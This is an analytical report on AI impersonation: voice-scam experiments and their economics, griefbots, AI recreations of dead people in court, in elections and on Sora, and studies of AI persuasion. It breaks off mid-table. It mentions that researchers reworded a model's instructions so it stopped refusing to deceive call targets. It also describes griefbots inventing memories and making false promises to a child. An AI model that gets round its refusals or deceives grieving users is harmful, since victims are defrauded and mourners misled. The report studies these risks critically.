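average accuracy = (AI voices identified + human voices identified) / 2

lowest: (70.3% + 24.3%) / 2 = 47.3%

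highest: (70.3% + 45.8%) / 2 = 58.1%

Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Someone who answered "AI" 70% of the time without listening would identify 70% of the AI voices and 30% of the human ones, much as these participants did. Their tendency to answer "AI" (c, as in the listening tests) was between about 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.10 for the more suspicious 2026 players of Müller and Choong's game. Participants who often used AI were no better at recognising it than those who never did.

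The scam scripts probably caused some of this suspicion. Before the scam tests, Heiding and colleagues had people rate neutral recordings. An AI voice from the company Sesame and the ElevenLabs clone both sounded as human to them as a real person did. Ratings of the callers fell when the scripts became scams. They fell for transcripts as well as recordings, so the words alone were enough to make people wary.

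Heiding and colleagues also interviewed 12 people. Several said that the voice in an AI call made them more suspicious, and that the same conversation seemed less artificial in writing. An unfamiliar synthetic voice can therefore make a scam less convincing than the same words in writing.

### Talking to an automated caller

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built ViKing, a system that, unlike a recording, could answer questions and respond to objections. Google software transcribed what the person said, an OpenAI language model composed a reply, and ElevenLabs software spoke it over the phone. The researchers gave the model a character to play, with a name, purpose, tone and backstory. The model refused to deceive people until the researchers reworded its instructions.

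In one experiment, 240 people recruited online played employees of an invented company who had access to both sensitive and harmless information. ViKing called them and tried to obtain the sensitive information. One of four groups received no warning about such calls, and the other three received increasingly explicit warnings. Overall, 52% of participants disclosed sensitive information. The rate was 77% in the group with no warning and 33% in the group with the most explicit warning.

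The warnings made a large difference, but the percentages may not apply outside the experiment. The information belonged to a company that didn't exist, so participants lost nothing by disclosing it, and some may have thought answering the caller was part of their role. Others may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were observing them. Figueiredo and colleagues also caution against applying the results directly to the real world.

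Most participants (68%) found the conversation realistic, and 46% found the caller mostly or highly credible. Those who found the call realistic were more likely to disclose information. ViKing used stock voices and did not imitate anyone the participants knew, so its success came from the character's story and its ability to keep a conversation going.

The four groups differed only in their warnings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human caller would have done better. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) describes a study of romance scams that compared the two. AI persuaded people to install a suspicious app 46% of the time, and humans 18%. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger is cheap automation, not superior persuasion. That may therefore be true of a single short call but not of a relationship that a scammer builds over time.

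### What an automated call earns

ViKing's successes cost between $0.50 and $1.16 each, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned the participants. Multiplying the cost of a success by the success rate gives the cost of a call:

no warning: $0.50 × 77% ≈ $0.38

strongest warning: $1.16 × 33% ≈ $0.38

The warnings raised the cost of each success only because more calls failed. If one call in 100 succeeded, each success would cost about $38. The scammer would profit only if each success brought in more than that.

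A caller's expected profit is

hourly profit = calls per hour × share who pay × average payment − hourly cost

Heiding and colleagues estimate that a phone scam using a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour. They expect scams using AI voices from Llama, OpenAI and Play.AI to lose money too, but those using three other AI voices to earn between $1 and $3 an hour. They also estimate that building the AI system would take an engineer 260 hours at $62 an hour, for a total cost of $16,120. The hourly profit for each profitable voice is this cost divided by the hours of continuous calling needed to recover it. With ElevenLabs, recovering it would take 226 days, so the profit is $16,120 / (226 × 24) = $2.97 an hour.

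| Voice | Days of continuous calling to break even | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 226 | $2.97 |
| Gemini | 282 | $2.38 |
| Sesame | 655 | $1.03 |

AI voices have an advantage over human callers only if the humans are paid American wages. If a caller in the United States costs $33 an hour (an invented figure), a loss of $27 an hour means that the calls bring in $6 an hour. A caller paid $2 an hour would then yield a profit of $4 an hour, more than any of the AI voices. Heiding, the lead author, has commented online that a worker in the Philippines on about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than AI, though he expects this to change in the coming years. The size of victims' payments matters as much as the wage. One payment as large as Brightwell's $15,000 would cover about 455 hours of calls at $33 an hour.

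Small changes in the success rate can also have a large effect, because the profit is a small difference between income and costs. Suppose an AI caller brings in $8 an hour and costs $5, again with invented figures. If a quarter fewer people pay, income falls to $6 and profit to $1, and recovering the development cost takes 672 days of calling. If twice as many people pay, profit rises to $11 and recovering the cost takes 61 days. The survey doesn't show which case is more realistic, because people who say they might comply may not actually pay.

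The number of simultaneous calls could matter more than the wage or the success rate. The break-even times appear to assume one call at a time, but software can make many at once. With 100 lines, each earning $2.97 an hour, the developer would recover $16,120 in a little over two days. But calling on that scale attracts attention. During Tu and colleagues' experiment, the university's telephone office began blocking some calls within four and a half hours because there were too many at once. By then, one department had noticed the scam and emailed its staff a warning.

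Development may also now cost less than the estimate assumes. The Financial Times' *Voice phishing is AI fraud in real time* reports that a calling system that once needed several tools can now be built in minutes with a single speech model and publicly available code. Even if development still took 40 hours, instead of 260, the ElevenLabs system would break even in 35 days instead of 226.

Impersonating a relative takes more work than a call about a bank card. The scammer has to find, for example, a recording of a daughter, her mother's phone number and enough family details to make the story plausible, and repeat this for every family. The extra work is worthwhile only if it increases the payments by more than it costs. AI may already do such research cheaply for email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a study of fraudulent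 emails tailored to the recipient, estimates that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Heiding adds that, for email, AI is more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries.

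## Chatbots that simulate the dead for the bereaved

Most griefbots are disclosed as simulations and are often built by the people who use them, so they don't rely on users mistaking them for the real person, as scam calls do. But a griefbot can still stir the user's feelings for the dead person, and it can lead the user to believe that the person would have said what the software generated.

### What the services take in and give back

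Some people prepare the material for their griefbot while they are alive. Customers of HereAfter AI tell their life story to a chatbot or a human biographer, according to Practical Ethics' *On Grief and Griefbots* (2023). Relatives can later ask questions and hear answers in the recorded voice. The person has agreed to this and chosen the stories, and when the service plays back recordings, the answers are the person's own words.

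Survivors supply Project December and Séance AI with the dead person's journals, social media posts and text messages, which the platforms use to produce a chatbot that replies in writing, according to *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, a 2026 article from CU Boulder. Unlike a recording, the chatbot can answer questions about things the dead person never mentioned. According to Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Project December first ran on a model from OpenAI, which reportedly withdrew access because the site broke its safety guidelines. The site then switched to its own technology.

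Avatars add a moving face or body. Some start-ups offer virtual reality in which a client walks beside a hologram of the dead person, and a South Korean broadcaster filmed a mother, Jang Ji-Sun, meeting a simulation of her daughter.

Most of the companies are American, according to Nowaczyk-Basińska in Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*. CU Boulder's article presents HereAfter AI, Project December and Séance AI as current services. HereAfter and Project December charge a subscription or an upfront fee, according to Michigan Public's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive*, an August 2025 NPR report. CTech's *The rise of deathbots* reports that some services are free.

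Mourners can also simulate the dead without using any of these companies. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 users in China, 17 of whom had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from ByteDance. Others had used DeepSeek, ChatGPT or Xingye, also known as Talkie. The user describes the dead person to the chatbot and, on some platforms, can add a voice made from old recordings, though Li and Lan say this takes a lot of time and technical effort. Rules written only for griefbot companies would not cover most of these users.

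### Playing along with a simulation

Even weak chatbots could hold a mourner's attention. For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed ten mourners for about an hour each. The mourners had used Project December, the companion app Replika or, in one case, a chatbot the mourner had programmed himself. Five of the chatbots simulated the dead person, and the rest acted as a friend or romantic partner. One Replika user complained that his chatbot lost track of the conversation within two sentences.

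The participants insisted that they knew the chatbot was not the dead person. One man still found it "strangely therapeutic" to talk with a simulation of his father. The chatbot offered to pray for him, as his father would have done, and the prayer brought back memories. Another man, who had lost a close friend suddenly, said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him." Xygkou and colleagues describe this as a temporary suspension of disbelief, like that of someone watching a play.

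### A grandmother in the first or third person

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters who the software presents itself as. They had 16 people aged 22 to 50 exchange text messages with two simulations of someone they had lost, for about 20 minutes each and in random order. One wrote in the first person as the dead person, and the other in the third person, like a family archivist. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4 and the participant's description of the person. A researcher checked and lightly edited the replies, so each took 60 to 90 seconds to arrive.

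Most participants found the first-person version more vivid and comforting. CU Boulder's article says they preferred it "across the board", but the paper includes exceptions. One woman preferred the third-person version because it felt less like impersonation, and called the first-person version "almost too real". Another thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother, who used to talk at her instead of with her.

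Third-person narration did not reliably keep participants at a distance. In several sessions, they addressed the archivist as "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself. One man asked his grandfather directly whether he was on the right path. The reply described, in the third person, what his grandfather would have told him, and the man answered, "That sounds like him." Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator.

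Participants cared more about the choice of words than about facts. A simulated stepfather got the details of his life right but called one man "champ", which the real stepfather would never have done, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman noticed Spanish phrases that her grandmother would not have used, but decided to overlook them. In a text chat, participants had little besides the wording to tell them who was speaking, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the apparent speaker from the effect of the wording.

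The simulations were convincing even though GPT-4 had only a description, not an archive of messages. One participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it had come from. The question would suit almost anyone who looks after other people, but the participant's own memories made it seem personal. A griefbot may therefore need less information than a scammer posing as a relative, because its user helps create the illusion, while the scammer's victim may be looking for mistakes.

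### Months of corrections

Manning and colleagues observed a single session, whereas Li and Lan's participants had used their griefbots for one month to two years, and half had used them for more than six months. These users controlled what information the software had, and one woman left out family matters she considered shameful. When a simulated father sounded wrong, his daughter told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man whose simulated uncle forgot things reasoned that forgetfulness was normal at his uncle's age. Serious errors could still remind users that they were talking to software.

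Corrections make a griefbot more like the person the user wants to talk to, who may differ from the person who died. The daughter who corrected her simulated father also said she would gradually forget his stern side, because she didn't want him to become like that. A griefbot corrected this way would probably endorse plans the real father would have opposed. That endorsement would carry his authority, and might strengthen a decision his daughter had already half made.

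### Invented memories and advice

One of Li and Lan's participants showed an old photograph to a griefbot simulating her dead grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy, and that the granddaughter had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this, and she couldn't ask her grandmother whether it had happened. She wondered whether she had forgotten it or the software had made it up. It is far more likely that the software made it up, since its only information about the two of them came from her.

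She knew all along that she was talking to software, but knowing this didn't help her tell which statements about her grandmother were true. A chatbot can therefore deceive people about what the real person did, thought or wanted, even when they know they are talking to a chatbot.

Chatbots that simulate the dead can lead bereaved people to believe invented things about the person they lost. The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this harm "mnemonic distortion", according to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), a blog post on Ward's November 2026 paper. Accurate and invented replies come in the same voice and style, so the accurate ones make the invented ones credible. Ward compares this to reading a biography of a familiar author, where readers who find that the parts they already know are correct tend to believe the rest. She argues that even people who only want to feel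 close to the dead are not protected, because someone who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought.

Ward accepts that memories of the dead change even without griefbots, for example when a brother tells his version of a family story. But Ward argues that a griefbot's inventions are harder to check, because the brother was there and his sister can ask him how he knows.

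An experiment in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (Hedrih, 2026) supports part of Ward's argument. A chatbot that slipped small pieces of misinformation into a conversation increased people's false memories and reduced their correct ones. The study did not involve griefbots, so it suggests that a chatbot can distort memory without imitating someone the user trusts, but it doesn't show whether a grandmother's voice would make the distortion worse.

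Invented advice raises the same problem. One woman in the study by Xygkou and colleagues used a simulation of her father to work through her feelings. She found its reactions somewhat more convincing than what she would have expected from other people who knew him, although those people had real memories of him. In the three user studies, this is the clearest case of a dead person's authority passing to software, but it is one person's account and includes no decision that she made as a result.

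None of the three studies measured whether a griefbot changed what people bought, believed or decided. They also had no comparison group that received the same advice from an ordinary chatbot, so they can't show how much of a griefbot's influence comes from imitating the dead person.

### Advertising, fees and leaving

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge explored the commercial risks by inventing three services and their users. The researchers say that existing technology could provide these services. The scenarios show how a griefbot could exploit its users, but not how often any company does so.

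In the first scenario, a woman called Bianca can't afford €50 a month for MaNana, a service that simulates dead grandmothers, so she accepts a free version with advertising. One evening she calls the simulation while making her grandmother's spaghetti carbonara, and it advises her to order the dish from a delivery company. She feels she has disrespected her grandmother's memory. She can delete her own account but not the simulation.

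Bianca notices the advertisement because her grandmother would never have said that. This fits the reaction to "champ" in Manning and colleagues' study, and it suggests that a crude advertisement in a dead person's voice could backfire. A company that knew more about the real grandmother could make its advertising harder to recognise, for example by recommending the brand of pasta she always bought.

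The second service, Paren't, simulates a dead mother for her eight-year-old son, Sam. She prepared the simulation before she died, and at first it seems to comfort him. But when Sam refers to her in the past tense, it corrects him and says that she will always be there. Later it describes an upcoming meeting in person. In the scenario, the false promise comes from software that keeps up the role of a loving mother, not from anyone trying to sell Sam something. A child is less able than an adult to recognise the role as fiction.

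In the third scenario, a dying man secretly prepays for 20 years of a service called Stay so that his adult children can talk to him after his death. His son ignores the invitation but keeps getting messages, some written by the simulation. His daughter finds the conversations comforting at first, then exhausting, but feels guilty about stopping because her father wanted her to have them. When she asks the company to switch the simulation off, it refuses because her father signed the contract.

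Alex Quinn, chief executive of the company that owns the avatar maker StoryFile, told NPR that hearing an avatar of his grandmother say anything inauthentic would put him off as a customer. But he was "absolutely interested" in other kinds of advertising, such as commercial breaks in conversations with the dead. He also suggested that avatars could ask users about their tastes, such as their favorite athlete, and that advertisers could use the answers.

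Those questions could be more manipulative than the advertisements Quinn rejects. A user can recognise a sales pitch and resent it, as Bianca does, but a question about sport from a simulated grandfather sounds like ordinary affection. The user might tell him things they would never tell a market researcher.

James Hutson, who studies AI at Lindenwood University, expects people to get used to advertising by griefbots, as they did to commercials on paid streaming services. He points out that a digitally altered Fred Astaire was selling vacuum cleaners in the 1990s, a decade after his death. But most of Astaire's audience had never met him, whereas a griefbot could time its advertising and would be addressing someone who loved the person it imitates.

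Michigan Public names no griefbot that carries such advertising. It cites a forecast that the digital afterlife industry will quadruple to nearly $80 billion within a decade, but that industry also includes managing dead people's accounts and other digital assets. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska mention that Microsoft has patented software for recreating dead people as chatbots, but a patent is weak evidence that a company plans to sell a product.

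Subscriptions create a risk even without advertising. At MaNana's fictional price, a user who leaves after three months pays €150, and one who stays for two years pays €1,200, so the company earns most from people who can't bring themselves to leave. It could have the simulation plead with them to stay, but the Stay scenario shows that this may be unnecessary, because the daughter's own guilt keeps her from leaving. A single upfront fee removes the incentive to prolong use, although it also gives the company less reason to keep the service running.

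### Comfort and dependence

Defenders of griefbots can point to a change in how psychologists think about grief. Many older treatments aimed to help mourners detach from the dead. In 1996, Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman set out the theory of continuing bonds, which holds that a lasting inner connection with the dead is a normal part of mourning and can help people cope. Some therapists ask clients to write letters to the person they have lost. A griefbot also replies, and Xygkou and colleagues suggest that this made their participants feel that someone had received the message.

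Li and Lan describe a woman who felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said that when she talked to the simulation, "it felt like she was forgiving me", though she knew it wasn't real. When another participant tried talking to a friend about her grandfather's death, the friend told her to move on. A griefbot is available at any hour, and users don't have to worry about talking to it too much.

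Xygkou and colleagues report that about 10% of bereaved people develop prolonged grief disorder, in which intense longing and emotional numbness persist for more than six or twelve months. The disorder can raise the risk of suicide. Li and Lan warn that relying on a griefbot for a long time could help a mourner avoid facing the loss. A person with prolonged grief would also be an especially profitable subscriber, and probably the least able to resist a griefbot's plea to stay.

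Users worry about dependence, though often in other people. According to CU Boulder's article, all 16 participants in the Colorado study said they would use the technology again, but almost all feared what it might do to grieving relatives. One woman said no answer would ever be enough for her brother, who still struggled to understand a death months later, and thought he could become addicted to asking the simulation for an explanation.

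The studies give good evidence that some people find griefbots comforting, but they can't show whether the comfort lasts or how many people are harmed. Li and Lan recruited on social media and required at least a month of use, which excludes anyone who tried a griefbot once and found it upsetting. Manning and colleagues recruited people willing to try one, and asked about their emotional readiness first. Ten of their 16 participants had lost a grandparent, none had lost a partner or child, and only two had been bereaved for less than a year. *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'* (Beauchemin, 2026) describes a survey in which most Canadians said they would not turn to such a chatbot after losing their partner.

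The samples are also too small to show much about the most vulnerable users. The three studies had 52 participants in total, and if those participants were typical of bereaved people, about five would have had prolonged grief disorder. None of the studies followed similar mourners who did not use a griefbot. Most people's grief eases with time, so a user who feels better after six months might have improved without the griefbot.

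### Proposed design rules

Designers first need to consider whether the dead person agreed. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska discuss proposals by Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, who argue that companies should treat a person's data with the respect museums owe to human remains, and not use it solely for profit. Öhman and Floridi would ban people from recreating relatives and friends who had not consented. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban would be unworkable, partly because companies could not easily verify consent. They suggest prompting users during set-up to consider what the dead person would have wanted, for example by asking whether the two ever discussed how that person wished to be remembered. This safeguard is weak because it relies on the judgment of someone who already wants the griefbot.

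Consent from the dead is not enough either, because the father in the Stay scenario had consented but his children had not. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want agreement from both sides. According to a University of Cambridge summary of their work, they recommend ways for people to end the relationship with emotional closure, and design rules that prevent griefbots from advertising or being active on social media. A rule against advertising would have to cover questions that collect information for advertisers, or companies could adopt Quinn's suggestion instead.

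The Cambridge researchers propose that companies retire a simulation when the person who supplied the data asks, or automatically after a long period without use. Google does something similar with accounts inactive for at least two years. Some families might want a digital funeral. These rules don't settle what should happen when relatives disagree, as they might if the daughter in the Stay scenario had wanted to keep talking to her father. Stopping all messages to her brother without deleting the simulation would solve part of that problem.

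The researchers also want to restrict griefbots to adults. They cite the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who observed children with interactive toys for decades and found that children readily form close bonds with machines that seem "alive enough". Experiments by Jesse Bering and colleagues suggest that even very young children believe the mind can survive the body's death. A child might therefore take a simulated mother's promises literally. Replika already limits its app to adults.

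An age limit would also rule out some careful uses. On special days, a software engineer in the study by Xygkou and colleagues lets his older daughter talk to a simulation of her grandfather, whom she never met. He explains the answers to her and steps in when the simulation can't answer. Manning, who lost his sister when they were children, told CU Boulder that he found it very frightening to imagine himself at 11, alone at night with a chatbot that answered as her. The two situations differ mainly in whether an adult is present, which an age limit doesn't account for.

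Another proposal is to regulate griefbots as medical devices. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska consider this too restrictive, and also too narrow because it would cover only griefbots meant to help people process grief and not services like MaNana, which offers companionship and entertainment. They prefer what they call meaningful transparency, in which a service makes clear that the user is talking to AI and warns of the risks beforehand, much as broadcasters warn that flashing images can cause seizures.

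Such warnings might deter some vulnerable people from starting, but reminders that a griefbot is software would probably do little once a conversation is under way. The users in all three studies already knew it was software, and in Manning and colleagues' experiment people still addressed the dead person directly even when a narrator spoke openly about that person. The woman with the photograph needed to know whether the story about the scarf came from her own material or from the model. Li and Lan suggest that designers consider how to flag such generated memories. A service could mark each reply that goes beyond what the user supplied. These marks would interrupt the illusion customers pay for, so few companies are likely to add them voluntarily.

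## The dead made to speak to courts, voters and the public

Most people who talk to a griefbot chose to. Other AI recreations of the dead address people who never asked for them, such as a judge or an electorate, and their makers openly want to influence that audience. *Artificially alive*, an analysis of 50 cases from the United States, Europe, the Near East and East Asia, found both kinds, as well as dead celebrities recreated for entertainment. Audiences in the public cases usually know that the speaker is dead, so any influence the recreation has can't come from making them believe the person is alive.

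### The Pelkey video

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old US Army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation at a stoplight in Chandler, Arizona. The Akron Legal News reports that Pelkey, who was unarmed, had got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's vehicle. A jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

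Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had struggled to write a statement of her own. At the sentencing on 1 May 2025, she played a video in which an AI copy of her brother spoke to the court. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that Wales wrote the copy's words herself and meant to sway the judge.

The copy began by saying it was a version of Pelkey recreated with AI from his picture and voice. It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." It didn't ask for any particular sentence. The video also included real footage of Pelkey and a picture altered to make him look old. According to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), the video ended with the copy saying it was going fishing.

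After an AI avatar of a slain man delivered a victim statement in court, Judge Todd Lang said, "I loved that AI." PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him telling the family that although they had demanded the maximum sentence, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it". He added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence."

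The words "as you saw it" show that Lang knew the family had created the message. Yet he then treated the decision to leave out the request as Pelkey's, when it was Wales's.

Wales also made her brother more forgiving in the script than the family was. This makes it more plausible that she was trying to express his views and not just her own. The forgiveness also made Pelkey more sympathetic, which was part of the defence's complaint. Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, who received no notice of the video, told ABC News in a story carried by WOKV that the judge had heard a "kinder, more gentle" version of Pelkey.

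### What the sentence can't show

Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter. The prosecution had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the later appeal ruling at length, explains that 10.5 years was both the standard term and the longest available, because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating circumstances.

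Nobody knows what Lang would have decided without the video, so the extra year and a half can't be taken as a measure of its effect. He had heard the case, and the family had asked for the maximum. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, reports that Lang also received nearly 50 written statements about Pelkey and heard 10 spoken ones. Any of these could have led him to go beyond the prosecution's request.

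Lang imposed the longest term available, so the copy's message of forgiveness can't have shortened the sentence. If he would have chosen 10.5 years anyway, the video had no effect on the sentence. If he would otherwise have chosen a term between the two sides' requests, it added between 1.5 and 3.5 years. In that case, a message of forgiveness led to a harsher punishment, presumably because it made Pelkey's death feel like a greater loss.

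Even a known effect of the video would not isolate the source effect, because Lang never heard Wales read the script herself.

### The appeal

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out his manslaughter sentence. His new lawyer, Kristen Reller, had argued that the video did not disclose who wrote the words, that it gave them an authenticity they would have lacked if a relative had read them aloud, and that Horcasitas had no meaningful chance to rebut it. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the state and the family said the video clearly credited Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings. The state added that the message matched a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother had read in court.

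The three judges accepted the real footage but not the AI copy of Pelkey. They compared the copy with photographs of a police officer's children at his grave, which had been used in an earlier murder case. Those photographs had come close to being unfairly prejudicial, but they recorded a real event, while the video presented what Pelkey's sister imagined. The judges wrote that it "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed he would have said and what he did say. The copy had also called itself a true representation of him, and the judges wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error."

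The court said there was "no question" that the video had played a role, although it could not tell precisely how. It found the sentencing unfair because the judge had relied on unreliable material, but this doesn't establish that the sentence would otherwise have been shorter. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the court reviewed the case only for fundamental error because the defence had not objected at the hearing. This makes the ruling stronger than it might have been.

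Gault reports that Lang will also handle the resentencing, where Wales is prepared to read the same script herself. This would be close to an experiment, with the same judge and words but a different speaker, except that Lang has already seen the video and knows a higher court rejected his first sentence for relying on it. He might give a shorter term out of caution, or the same term because he remembers the video. As of October 2026, the hearing had no firm date.

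### Joaquin Oliver's interview

Wales scripted her brother's words in advance, whereas the parents of Joaquin Oliver created an AI copy of him that could answer questions. A gunman killed Joaquin, who was 17, and 16 other people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. On 4 August 2025, which would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday, the journalist Jim Acosta published an interview with the copy. When Acosta asked how to reduce gun violence, it recommended stronger gun laws, mental-health support and community engagement.

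Joaquin's parents, Manuel and Patricia Oliver, campaign for gun control and had used his likeness before. In 2020 they released a video in which a simulated Joaquin urged people to vote. In 2024 they helped start a campaign that called members of Congress using the cloned voices of Joaquin and other people killed with guns. Manuel Oliver told Acosta that he knew the copy could not bring his son back, but that hearing the voice again was a blessing. He later replied to critics of the AI that the real problem was that someone had shot his son.

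Many of those critics said that Acosta should have interviewed living survivors, who can describe what they saw and answer questions about it. The copy's answer was so general that a language model could have given it without knowing anything about Joaquin, but such an answer can sound like testimony when it is presented as the words of a murdered teenager.

Andrew Pollack, whose daughter Meadow died in the same shooting, blames officials' failures rather than weak gun laws. If he made a copy of Meadow that agreed with him, viewers would see copies of two victims contradict each other and have no way to find out what either victim had believed.

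### Dead leaders in election campaigns

In January 2024, a month before Indonesia's general election, Golkar party deputy chairman Erwin Aksa posted a video in which Suharto asked people to vote for the party's candidates. Suharto had ruled Indonesia for 32 years, with Golkar as his political organisation, and died in 2008. Aksa said the video was made with AI. Critics objected to reviving a dictator to win votes.

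Golkar's vote rose by about 6 million, from about 17 million in 2019 to about 23 million in 2024. The video drew more than 4.7 million views on X, which would not account for the whole increase even if every view had won the party a new voter. People also saw the video elsewhere, but Golkar had a more obvious advantage that year because it backed Prabowo Subianto, who won the presidency.

That same month, an AI copy of M. Karunanidhi appeared on a large screen at a book launch in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, wearing his familiar yellow scarf and dark glasses. Karunanidhi, who had been the state's chief minister five times, died in 2018. The copy congratulated the author, a party colleague, and praised the leadership of M. K. Stalin, Karunanidhi's son and the chief minister at the time. Stalin's party wrote the script. Its alliance won all 39 of the state's seats in that year's national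 election, but it had won 38 in 2019, so there was almost no room for the copy to make a visible difference.

Both leaders were so well known that few voters could have thought they were still alive. A speaking copy might still revive old loyalty to the leader and attach it to the party, much as people seem to transfer their feelings about someone they know to a stranger who looks slightly similar. An old photograph on a poster might do this too, and we can't tell from either campaign whether the speaking copy was more effective.

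### Celebrities on Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora, released on 30 September 2025, required living people's consent before users could depict them, but let users make videos of dead public figures. Users soon posted clips of Robin Williams, Martin Luther King Jr. and others. Williams's daughter Zelda and King's daughter Bernice each asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

OpenAI first said that representatives of a recently deceased person could ask it to block the use of that person's likeness. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of King after users made disrespectful ones. OpenAI said there were strong free-speech reasons for allowing depictions of historical figures, but that families should ultimately have control. Whatever legal rights heirs have, under this arrangement a family has to discover the problem and complain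 before the company acts.

Most of these clips were jokes and were not meant to persuade anyone. But the same tool could have produced a clip of King endorsing a candidate, and he has more authority with most Americans than whoever would write the script.

### Testing a message from the dead

*Resurrecting Historical Figures* describes an experiment on whether a face and voice make such messages more persuasive. Its 813 participants received the life story of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie, told in the first person, either as a deepfake video or as text with the same wording. The text drew people into the story significantly more than the video did. This greater absorption led them to find the message more realistic and credible, identify more with the scientist, and be more willing to share the story.

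The researchers assigned the format at random, so the difference in absorption is good evidence against a general advantage for video. The later links are less certain, since people may become absorbed in a story because they find it credible. Flaws in the videos may also have put viewers off, as an avatar with the listener's own face did in Weisman and Peña's experiment.

The experiment did not measure the source effect, because Einstein or Curie was the apparent speaker in both formats. That would require a third version in which, for example, an actor or biographer told the same story. The audience for the life stories also had no decision to make, whereas Lang had to choose a sentence. If the result did apply in court, Reller would be wrong that the lifelike copy made the words powerful, and a first-person script on paper might have moved Lang as much.

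In *Let the Dead Talk* (2023), Hang Lu and Haoran Chu studied deepfake "resurrection" stories about drunk driving and domestic violence, which are closer to the Pelkey video. The University of Florida's *Chris Chu Co-Authors Research Papers on Deepfake Narratives* reports that audiences' reactions depended on how realistic the story seemed and how much compassion and surprise they felt. Surprise should fade as such videos become common, so reactions to an early case like Pelkey's may be a poor guide to later ones.

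### Speaking for someone who can't object

Defenders of these copies point out that families have always spoken for their dead, at funerals and in court. Arizona lets victims' relatives address a judge in their own words or by video, without being cross-examined. Wales did what the law already permitted and told the court that the figure was AI. She compares the technology to photography, which courts also took years to accept.

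Critics reply that the copy makes Wales's statement appear to be Pelkey's. If Wales says, "I think Chris would have forgiven you," the judge can consider how well she knew him and whether grief has softened her memory. If the copy says, "I forgive you," the judge has no similar way to weigh the claim, because the apparent speaker never made it and can't correct it. In the Colorado griefbot experiment, people found a simulation more vivid when it wrote as the dead person instead of about them.

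Disclosure is also an incomplete defense because telling an audience that software made a video doesn't tell them who wrote the words or what evidence supports them. Full disclosure in the Pelkey case would have included both, but it might have made little difference. Lang seems to have understood that the family was speaking for Pelkey, and he still praised Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness."

Wales told Gault that her brother's sentiment will stay the same at the new hearing and only the delivery will change. The family loses something by giving up the copy only if the delivery has an effect, and in that case the critics are right that the copy adds something beyond the sister's words. Defenders can answer that the copy gives a stranger a fair sense of her brother, but real footage, which the appeal court allowed, can do much of that.

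allAfrica's *AI Can Make the Dead Talk* raises the question of who is brought back and for whose benefit. Suharto's copy asked for votes for the party that made it, and Karunanidhi's praised his party's leader. Joaquin Oliver's parents had him support their cause, though they may well be right about what he would have thought. The Pelkey script is a partial exception because it was gentler than the family's own demands.

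The objection to invented words would not apply to a copy that only read what the dead person had written. Pelkey's family had a statement of this kind, which his brother read in court. If a cloned voice had read it, the judge would have had to ask only whether that voice gave Pelkey's own words more weight than his brother's did.

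## What more capable models could add

In most cases so far, a person wrote the copy's words or a caller followed a short script. A more capable model could run the conversation itself, perhaps better than the human impersonator. How much that would add depends partly on how persuasive models are when they aren't imitating anyone. Researchers have measured this far more thoroughly than they have measured impersonation.

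### Models arguing as strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers were at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

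The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group, more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
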